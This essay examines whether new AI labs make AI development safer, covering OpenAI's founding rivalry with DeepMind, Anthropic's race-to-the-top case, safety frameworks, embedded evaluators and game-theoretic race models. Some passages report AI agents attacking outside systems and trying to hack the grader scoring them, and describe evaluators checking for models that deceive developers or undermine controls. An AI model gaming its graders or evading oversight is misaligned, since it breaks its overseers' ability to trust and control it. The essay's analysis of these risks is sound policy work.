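This account comes from Musk, who no longer speaks to Page. The New York Times (2023) interviewed two guests from the birthday party where they argued and gives a milder version, in which Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete and the best to win. If the party was in July 2015, the insult can't have started OpenAI, because Altman had proposed the lab in May. (Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the quarrel in 2013.) But if Page was anywhere near as relaxed as Musk remembers, that was a serious problem for the one-lab plan, because DeepMind's owner might not care about safety however careful its researchers were.

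### A nonprofit in a hurry

Altman invited Brockman, Musk, Sutskever and a few others to the Menlo Park dinner in July 2015 to discuss what kind of organisation could make AI beneficial. Brockman recalls in *My path to OpenAI* that the organisation clearly had to be a nonprofit, "without any competing incentives to dilute its mission", and that it had to do cutting-edge research, which meant hiring the world's best researchers.

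On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to the whole OpenAI team the next day, and he proposed giving everyone a rise. OpenAI added $100,000 to each salary. Altman's claim was hearsay, but it fits badly with Mallaby's picture of DeepMind as a "super chill" company that winter. By February Musk was telling his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of building a "deep mind" within two or three years was probably above 10%, and that OpenAI needed "a high sense of urgency".

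Within about a year of the launch, Musk had begun to doubt OpenAI's nonprofit structure. The Verge reports that he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because there was less urgency. A lab without shareholders was supposed to be free to take its time, but Musk now saw that as a defect because of a rival. This is the clearest sign in these emails that DeepMind's founders had a point about races, though OpenAI was the lab in a hurry. Musk wanted to speed up hiring and research, and he did not suggest skipping any safety work.

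Money did more than urgency to end the original plan. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI had to have the best AI results each year, and that this required going from 600 GPUs, the processors used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware in all, which Google could easily afford but was an absurd sum for a charity. That November Brockman wrote in his private notes that he and Sutskever really wanted a for-profit company. He also wrote that they couldn't tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted three months later "then it was a lie".

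OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 with a cap on investors' returns. In January 2026 it described itself as a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter, controlled by a nonprofit whose stake was worth about $130 billion. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. So by OpenAI's own account, competition weakened the structure that was meant to make it more trustworthy than its competitor. The nonprofit still has formal control, and investors now have a large interest in what it decides.

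### Sutskever's answer on openness

In January 2016 Hassabis sent Musk an essay by Scott Alexander. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever replied within the hour, and Musk answered him with "Yup". Internal Tech Emails gives Sutskever's reply in full. Sutskever summarised Alexander's argument fairly and disputed none of it. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

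The reply concedes most of the argument about arming the careless, at least for the period when it would matter. Its reason for openness is also competitive, since researchers like to publish and a lab that lets them can hire them away from Google. In the interview Alexander had criticised, Musk and Altman gave a different reason, that a well-meaning majority with AI would keep the "Dr. Evil" in check. Brockman still gave that reason in March 2016, in a draft answer to a Wired fact-checker, though he added that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

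It's hard to hold both that safety comes from many people having AI of about equal strength and that a lab should stop sharing as its AI becomes powerful, because stopping removes the protection just when people need it. The plan also requires OpenAI to recognise when it is getting close to powerful AI. The one-lab plan had a similar problem, since it depended on the lab knowing when to stop.

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, warned Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing, it might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free. In that case publishing would strengthen the monopoly that OpenAI was meant to prevent, since Google could copy any advance at once and run it on far more computers.

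### Did Musk use what he heard at SpaceX?

Mallaby's account of the double-cross includes a factual claim, that Musk and Reid Hoffman used what they had heard at the SpaceX meeting. The dates do not support this as an account of where OpenAI came from:

- **25 May 2015:** Altman proposes the lab to Musk.
- **24 June:** Altman sends a plan for its mission and governance, with Musk as one of five people in charge of the technology. Musk answers "Agree on all". Around the same time, Altman tells Brockman that the project is going ahead and that its purpose is "to build safe human-level AI".
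- **July:** The dinner in Menlo Park takes place.
- **14 August:** Musk hosts DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX.

The New York Times history dates the SpaceX meeting to August. It is better sourced than R&D World's account, which is looser about the order of events and could put the meeting before May 2015. Brockman's essay independently places the start of the project in June. Musk had already agreed to help run a rival lab by the time of DeepMind's presentation, so he did not need the presentation to give him the idea.

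This is arguably worse for Hassabis. Seven weeks after agreeing to the plan for a competitor, Musk sat on the board meant to oversee DeepMind's most important technology and heard its founders report. Nothing in the published emails suggests that he told them about the plan. He may have learned things that made him more anxious or helped him recruit, though there is no record of it. R&D World reports that he found the board "basically bullshit", which suggests he thought it couldn't restrain Google.

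Reid Hoffman, by contrast, isn't named in the emails that Altman and Musk exchanged in May and June, so he may have gone to the SpaceX meeting in good faith and become a donor afterwards.

### Two replies

Nando de Freitas, who spent about a decade at DeepMind and reported directly to Hassabis, read the emails when they came out in November 2024. In a statement that The Decoder quoted, he called most of their claims about DeepMind "absolute rubbish". He said he and his colleagues were simply scientists trying to understand intelligence and do good with it, and that they had opened their labs to visitors, especially Musk, who then "abused our openness".

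De Freitas was in a position to know, and he had no obvious reason to flatter DeepMind. He was by then a vice president at Microsoft AI, whose parent company was OpenAI's biggest partner. His denial is a good answer to Musk's "one mind to rule the world". It is a weaker answer to "Honest Thoughts", whose argument doesn't depend on the researchers' motives. Even well-meaning scientists at DeepMind worked for Google, which could decide what to do with their results.

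"The people must decide," he wrote, "and not a bunch of billionaires playing with scientists." He did not defend leaving the decision to DeepMind either. He agreed that concentrated power was dangerous but did not think a second lab funded by billionaires would solve the problem. Brockman had once imagined something closer to a solution. In July 2017 he sketched for Musk a future in which OpenAI would be a nonprofit, then a for-profit from 2018, then a government project. He wrote "when: ??" beside the last step.

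The other reply came from Ben Hoffman (not the donor), the blogger who wrote *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He considered two cases. In the first, OpenAI and DeepMind are doing work that could lead to superintelligence. Each lab then has reason to trust itself more than the other, even if both care about safety. One team worries that its rival will release something dangerous, so it skips some safety steps to get there first. The rival notices, worries in turn, and rushes out an AI that is "probably safe but they're not sure".

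The emails fit the first half of this story fairly well, and none of them were public when Ben Hoffman was writing. Musk wanted OpenAI to move faster because he feared DeepMind would win, and Zilis wanted DeepMind to move slower for the same reason.

He thought it more likely at the time that neither lab was working on anything close to superintelligence. If so, publishing the research would be good for the world, but OpenAI would be drawing money and attention away from people who studied the long-term problem directly. His example was the funder Open Philanthropy, which had just made its largest grant ever, to OpenAI, in return for a board seat. The grant was bigger than the funder's recent grants to four organisations concerned with AI risk combined. This half of the argument has held up less well, because OpenAI's work turned out to matter a great deal for building more general AI.

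He spoke well of the people involved. He had lived with Paul Christiano, one of OpenAI's safety researchers, and thought him one of the most careful thinkers in the field. But he couldn't see why safety research belonged in the same organisation as an attempt to make AI more powerful. He never considered what Google might do with a superintelligence that worked exactly as intended, so he didn't address the strongest part of OpenAI's case.

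### Accidents and abuse

DeepMind's founders worried mostly that a race might lead someone to build an AI that nobody could control, while OpenAI's founders worried mostly that a monopolist might control its AI and use it to rule everyone else. Both groups can be right, and a second lab can make loss of control more likely while making dictatorship less likely.

Which matters more depends largely on how hard AI is to control. Alexander conceded that if control is easy, the main worry is who has it. If control is hard, the owner's intentions matter little. Brockman made the same point to Musk in January 2018, writing that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He also said in the email that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. No lab had done so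 by 2021. If OpenAI had, ownership would have been the main problem left, and the case for a second lab would look much stronger.

OpenAI's side faces a further difficulty, because a second lab prevents a monopoly only while it stays close to the first. Bostrom thought a close race would leave no time to pause for safety work. If OpenAI pulled far ahead, it would have time to be careful, but one lab would again be in charge.

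The founders don't seem to have settled which of these they wanted. Brockman's draft for Wired described many AIs of similar strength, but Altman's June 2015 plan was to create the first AGI, and Sutskever wrote in 2017 of locking down "an overwhelming hardware advantage". An undated note from the trial, which PC Gamer attributes to Altman, includes the line "race dynamics vs Demis + brain + whatever, gotta get there first". ("Brain" is probably Google Brain.) A lab that aims to get there first is offering itself as a better monopolist, so the case for it depends entirely on the nonprofit.

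Brockman also hoped OpenAI would keep the other labs "honest and open via leading by example". A rival that made DeepMind more careful would reduce the danger of accidents as well as the danger of monopoly. According to The Verge, Google's policy staff asked to speak to Musk in 2016 because they feared OpenAI would convince the public that closed-source AI was wrong, an early sign that Google was paying attention. But this was pressure on Google to publish more, which Hassabis had just told Musk was dangerous.

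## The case that a safety-minded competitor can raise standards

In 2021 several people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic. They hoped to improve other labs by example, as Brockman had, but those labs now included OpenAI. Two more people who had left OpenAI later started labs, Elon Musk with xAI in 2023 and Ilya Sutskever with Safe Superintelligence in 2024. All of these founders had to explain why another lab would make the world safer.

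### Three new labs

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a more specific reason. The founders thought safety researchers had to work on the most capable models, and so needed a lab that could build them and put safety first. Some of the founders had led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so they had already helped speed up the field.

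Anthropic took seriously the charge that it was adding to the race. It wrote that it must "make every effort" to keep safety research from hastening the release of dangerous technology. It therefore generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, and it held back the first version of its Claude model in 2022.

In March 2023, Musk registered xAI in Nevada and signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training their strongest models for six months. In April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was teaching its AI to lie for the sake of political correctness, and that he would build a truth-seeking alternative. When he launched xAI in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this wasn't realistic. Altman had reasoned almost the same way in May 2015. On safety, Musk thought a very curious AI would protect humanity because people are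 interesting. This idea includes no practice that rival labs could copy, so the case for xAI depends entirely on what xAI itself builds.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. They planned to make one product, a safe superintelligence, and to sell nothing before it. In their announcement, they said this would keep safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The plan resembles the secluded research centre that Hassabis once imagined, but Hassabis assumed that nobody outside could keep up. The three founders also promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. A lab with no product puts less pressure on rivals to release theirs quickly, but it also has few ways to raise their standards, because it has no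 customers to win by being careful.

The departures hurt OpenAI. Scott Alexander had described a hope that careful researchers would all join one team, but by 2024 they were spread over several companies. Within days of Sutskever's exit, OpenAI disbanded the team he had co-led, which studied how to control superintelligence.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic started from the belief that powerful AI was coming anyway. In 2023 it pointed out that the computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. Several of its founders had also worked out "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves with more computation and data. They wrote that they might prefer the change to take centuries, but that they had to prepare for what they expected.

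The next claim was that safety research needs the strongest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see whether a method keeps working as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only experiments on them would provide convincing evidence. Paying to use another company's model wouldn't be enough, because studying a model's inner workings or retraining it requires much deeper access.

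The last claim is that a leading lab can set norms that rivals copy. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a race to the top, and he explains how it should work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Other labs can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Talented people prefer responsible employers, so rivals have to match good practices or lose recruits. Detailed public accounts of risk also help outsiders oversee the whole industry. He says the idea does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, which distinguishes his position from the OpenAI trial note that said "gotta get there first". Anthropic doesn't have to win for this argument to work, as long as it matters enough for others to copy it.

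Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. When a candidate accepts a job because of some practice at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in the practice. This is believable, since labs compete for a small pool of researchers, and Sutskever had defended openness in 2016 as a way to recruit them. But Amodei names no practice and no company here, and a rival can take an interest in something without adopting it. Recruits also like fast progress and large computers, so competing for recruits doesn't push labs only towards safety.

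How much good a careful competitor can do depends on how hard AI is to control. In 2023 Anthropic described a range of possibilities:

- If control is easy, it matters much less what Anthropic does.
- If control is difficult but possible, a lab that finds good methods and spreads them could help to prevent a catastrophe.
- If control is impossible, Anthropic's job is to prove it and raise the alarm.

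Adding another fast-moving lab does the most harm if AI can't be controlled, and Anthropic warned that signs of this might be "sudden and hard to spot". By November 2026, Amodei was writing that the right choices could make the risks "very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

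### Customers, insurers and courts

Another version of the case relies on financial incentives rather than anyone's ideals. Businesses don't want AI that invents facts or deletes their files. Insurers charge more to cover risky products, courts award damages, and competitors point out each other's failures. If these pressures work, careless labs lose money until they improve.

The evidence for this is thin. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares. Because the airline paid rather than a lab, a case like this puts pressure on labs indirectly, through business customers who bear the cost and demand better models. Insurers can reward a careful lab only if they can tell it from a careless one, and they have no claims history for an AI catastrophe.

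Consumers may respond to reputation. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, an unsigned summary of Axios reporting, says that Anthropic topped Apple's download charts in the days after it refused the Pentagon's demands. But those users were reacting to a public quarrel with the government, not to the results of safety tests.

Safety risks do not seem to deter investors easily. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked outside computer systems. About two months later OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus, which also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. In a sign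 of caution, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

Market pressure works best against faults that customers notice and are harmed by. An AI that escaped control would harm people who never bought it, and the lab responsible could not pay for the damage. Market pressure is therefore weakest against the danger that most worried DeepMind's founders.

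### The spread of safety frameworks

A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model must pass at given levels of capability. Anthropic announced in March 2023 that it planned to make public commitments of this kind, and it published its framework that September. Other labs followed:

- **December 2023:** OpenAI published its first framework.
- **May 2024:** Google DeepMind published one, four days before 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would write frameworks too.
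- **February 2025:** Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks or drafts around the deadline they had accepted in Seoul.

By December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, was publishing an updated comparison of what the labs' policies had in common.

The order in which labs published their frameworks fits Amodei's theory, but the dates fit government pressure at least as well. Britain asked labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI announced that it was working on a framework the week before. For the labs that published in February 2025, the deadline explains the timing better than Anthropic's example does. METR, under an earlier name, had also been promoting the idea, so some labs may have acted on METR's advice rather than copied each other. These explanations are compatible, because governments could more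 easily ask every lab for a framework once one lab had written one.

California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, so it is hard to know which of them would keep one voluntarily. Labs can also loosen a framework after publishing it, as several, including Anthropic, have done.

Anthropic wasn't always the leader, either. When it announced plans in March 2023 to let an outside organisation evaluate its models, OpenAI was about to release GPT-4. OpenAI says it has supported independent testing of early versions of its models, before their release, since that launch.

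### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published their results in August. Anthropic's testers put the models in simulated high-stakes situations, often over long conversations, to find behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. VentureBeat reported that models that reason through a problem before answering generally resisted attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. Anthropic also found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned (closer to its makers' intentions) than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.

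Anthropic's decision to publish this result is good evidence that its testers were honest. The result also complicates the idea of one careful lab raising the others' standards, since OpenAI had the better model on these tests. Some of OpenAI's other models did worse, especially at refusing to help with simulated misuse.

No law required the exercise. Anthropic said that designing such tests involves so many choices that no research team can explore them all alone. This is a reason to cooperate, though a lab may try harder to fix its models if it knows a competitor will publish their faults. Competition also hindered cooperation. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI said the cutoff was unrelated to the exercise.

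### Outside evaluators inside the labs

The most recent case of copying began in September 2026, when Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, whatever other labs did. They would be able to watch Anthropic train its models as well as test the finished ones. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

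One of Amodei's reasons was the July attack by OpenAI's agents, whose targets included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the grader scoring their performance. He wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Altman said on 12 September, almost at once, that OpenAI would make the same commitment, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Keeping the promise took longer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI named four assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and each had a limited task:

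- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, would place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They would look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on them.
- **Transluce**, another research organisation, agreed to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
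- **METR** would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, would report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Many safety researchers thought this fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of assessors but agreed that they lacked employee-level access. Apollo, for instance, can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

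The White House may also have influenced OpenAI. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact that calls for outside evaluators and other checks. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. But Altman made that pledge 17 days before the Accord. Basu describes the Accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures.

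Rivalry therefore explains how quickly Altman promised to match Anthropic, but public alarm had already made such a promise more likely, and the Accord gave OpenAI a less demanding one to fulfil. Amodei also called on governments to require other labs to match Anthropic's commitment, so he was not relying on rivalry alone. Outside access had also spread earlier without one lab leading. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models.

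Even at Anthropic, competition limits what evaluators can tell the public. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where the missing evidence mattered, but readers have to take its word for much of what it found. Anthropic's reason may be a good one, because helping rivals move faster would make the race worse.

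A rival can copy embedded evaluation with little effort because nobody has agreed what it requires. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic admits that there are no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Yet it has chosen Accenture, a consulting firm, as a partner, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if labs ignore their findings.

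Embedded evaluation also weakens one of the original reasons for founding Anthropic. In 2023 Anthropic argued that serious safety research had to happen at a lab that builds large models. Apollo's researchers can now study some of OpenAI's unreleased models without training their own. They need OpenAI's permission, and a lab that cares about safety may be more willing to grant such access. Still, anyone who wants to do safety research has less reason to found a new lab than Anthropic's founders had in 2021.

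### Does a careful lab still speed up the race?

The main objection is that each new lab makes the others hurry, whatever its founders intended. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that a race to the top works better if you are the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom but didn't want the industry to regulate itself.

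A strong new model puts immediate pressure on competitors, who may lose customers to it, while a new safety practice helps only if competitors choose to adopt it. They may also adopt a weaker version, as OpenAI did with embedded evaluators. But a lab that joins a race among several others probably adds less pressure than OpenAI did in 2015, when DeepMind had few serious rivals. Anthropic could have used that argument to defend itself more easily when it was behind its competitors.

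Amodei replies that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would have been without the company. He says it has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to compare the risk, and Amodei, as its chief executive, is hardly a neutral judge. A simpler reply is that the race would go on anyway, so if careful people stay out, they leave it to careless ones. But every new lab can make this argument, as Musk did without offering his rivals any safety practice to copy.

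Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the labs should have asked for laws instead. According to Atlas Daily, he told Axios that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to make their voluntary commitments binding. Amodei says Anthropic has long supported some legal requirements, such as risk assessments for commercial models. In November 2026 he went further and proposed legislation including embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improving AI. He still believes in the race to the top, but now wants the law to require some of the practices Anthropic had hoped its rivals would copy.

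## When a race lowers the safety each lab chooses: the formal models

Nobody can observe how safely AI would be developed with one fewer lab, but game theorists can model it. They treat a race as a game and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Then they see how the equilibrium shifts when they add a player or enlarge the prize. The results show what has to be true for a second lab to make the world more dangerous, but they depend on numbers the modeller picks, so they aren't forecasts.

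Models of AI races usually assume that precaution slows a lab down, and calculate how much of it the labs choose to give up.

### Racing to the precipice

Two years before OpenAI existed, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a short model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set it up like this:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
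- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first.
- That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

If *μ* is large, ability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. If *μ* is small, corner-cutting decides it.

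Enmity measures how much a team dislikes a rival's safe success compared with its own. It ranges from *e* = 0, where a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, to *e* = 1, where a rival's safe AI is as bad to the team as a disaster. Shivon Zilis's plea to slow Hassabis down came close to *e* = 1, while Greg Brockman's remark that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies implies a lower value.

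Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader picks some level of safety *s*, and the runner-up has two options:

1. It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up.
2. It can undercut the leader. Because it is less capable, it has to bring its own safety down to just below *s* − Δ to win. This is worth about *s* − Δ, its chance of building a safe AI.

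The runner-up gains by undercutting if *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants its own AI to be as safe as possible without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it, so it chooses *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*), which means total safety if its lead Δ is bigger than *e*.

When enmity is 1, a runner-up that loses gets nothing, so it would drop every precaution to win. To stay ahead, the leader must then set its safety level no higher than its lead. If *μ* is also 1, the expected lead is 1/(*n* + 1), because *n* random points on a line from 0 to 1 divide it into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length. The expected risk of disaster is therefore 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), which is 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula gives the same figures.

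A team with no rivals would choose total safety, since it wins anyway. In this example, one competitor raises the risk from zero to 67%, and three more raise it only to 83%. This fits the idea that OpenAI did more to create a race than Anthropic did later. But the example assumes that a lone lab could make its AI completely safe and would want to.

Lower enmity reduces the risk considerably. With *e* = 0.5 the leader chooses *s* = 2Δ, and it chooses total safety whenever its lead is more than half of the scale, which happens a quarter of the time with two teams. The probability density of a lead of size Δ is 2(1 − Δ), so the overall risk is the integral of (1 − 2Δ) × 2(1 − Δ) from 0 to 0.5. This is 5/12, or 42%, which again matches the paper's formula. Halving the enmity between two teams therefore removes 25 percentage points of risk, while going from five hostile teams to two removes only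 17. If the model is roughly right, the hostility between Musk and DeepMind may have mattered as much as the number of labs.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

### Why knowing your rivals can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues get their most surprising result by varying what the teams know. They compare three cases, in which each team knows every team's capability, only its own, or none, not even its own. They thought the last case was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew what money and people they had but not how hard AI was to build.

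The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest in every row when the teams know nothing. A team that knows nothing already has a 1/*n* chance of winning, and any precaution it drops makes that win more dangerous. If it reduces its safety by a small *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The expected gain, *seε*/*μ*, equals the expected loss from the added danger, *ε*/*n*, when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. A runner-up that knows it is behind has no such reason to keep its precautions, because it won't win unless it takes more risk. The leader knows this and lowers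 its own safety in response.

Full information can be safer than partial information when enmity is low, as in the last row. A leader that can see it is comfortably ahead cuts fewer corners. A team that knows only its own weak position has to assume that its rival might be close, so it cuts corners even when the rival is weak too.

More teams can also make the race safer when each knows only its own capability. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, the formula gives a risk of about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

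Today's labs publish test scores with their AI models, so they know far more about each other than the ignorant teams do, although they can hide what they haven't released. This model doesn't justify more secrecy, because each team chooses its safety once and can't respond to what the others do. Teams can therefore use information only to judge how close the race is, and not to check that a rival has slowed down. Such checks matter a lot in models where the race goes on over time.

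### A race in which safety loses

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied a race with many steps. They simulated a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at normal speed. An unsafe one skips them and moves *s* times as fast. If a developer is unsafe throughout, it suffers a disaster with probability *p* and loses everything it has won.

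The race has a small benefit at each step and a big prize at the end. In a short race, the prize is nearly all that matters. In one of the paper's settings, the race has 100 steps, each with a benefit of 4, and the prize is worth 10,000, or 100 per step.

Call the payoff per step to each of two safe developers 1. They share the prize at the end of a full-length race. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they finish *s* times sooner and survive with probability 1 − *p*, so each gets *s*(1 − *p*). An unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize and gets 2*s*(1 − *p*), while the safe one gets nothing. With *s* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.6 the payoffs are:

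| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer gets | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer gets | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Each developer gets a higher payoff by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, so both choose to be unsafe and get 0.6 each, when they would have got 1 each if both had been safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither developer is reckless or stupid.

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones whenever *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, that is, when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But developers copy whoever is winning. If half of the population is safe, a safe developer averages half of 1 + 0, and an unsafe one averages half of 3*s*(1 − *p*). Safety spreads only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). Everyone would be better off safe, yet unsafe development takes over, when

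1 − 1/*s* < *p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

At *s* = 1.5 this range runs from 1/3 to 7/9. The dilemma is milder near the top of the range. At *p* = 0.7, an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 0.9, which is less than it would earn by staying safe, so two safe developers have no reason to switch. Safety still loses in a mixed population, because a safe developer who meets an unsafe one gets nothing. Reliable assurance that the other side will be safe would be enough to solve the problem at *p* = 0.7, but at *p* = 0.6 each developer would still be tempted to cheat.

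When the chance of disaster is above 7/9, developers choose safety without any rules. Han and colleagues conclude that rules would do harm when the chance is below 1/3, because two fast developers then earn more on average than two careful ones. That conclusion doesn't apply to the disasters that worried DeepMind's founders, because the model leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. In the main version of the game, a disaster harms only the developer who caused it, though the results also hold when the racers share the damage. A developer may reasonably accept a 30% chance of losing a prize, but that doesn't justify a 30% chance of killing bystanders.

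Some developers in the simulation start safe, then copy their rival's last move. This tit-for-tat strategy often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it doesn't change the outcome of a short race. In a very long race, the steady benefits outweigh the distant prize, and safe developers and copycats take over. If the risk is low enough, they may even be more careful than is good for them. The pressure to cut corners is therefore strongest when labs believe AGI is close, as Musk feared it was when he urged OpenAI to hurry in 2016.

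### Two firms that can stop

In 2026, when the heads of AI labs began to say in public that they would slow down if their rivals did, the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia studied why the labs weren't slowing down. Each of their two models has two firms, and both firms lose all of their future profits if a disaster occurs.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and that a firm that stops can't restart. The danger comes from advancing the technology, and it ends when both have stopped. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

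If each firm can see at once when the other stops, the race has a limit, which is the point beyond which a firm wouldn't want to go on even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there can be confident that its rival will see this and stop too. Competition still takes them further than a monopolist would go. In one example, each firm's market share depends on how far ahead it is. When that dependence is moderate, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 units of progress, while two rivals can go on to about 3.5. If being ahead has no effect on market share, there is no race and both figures are 1.0.

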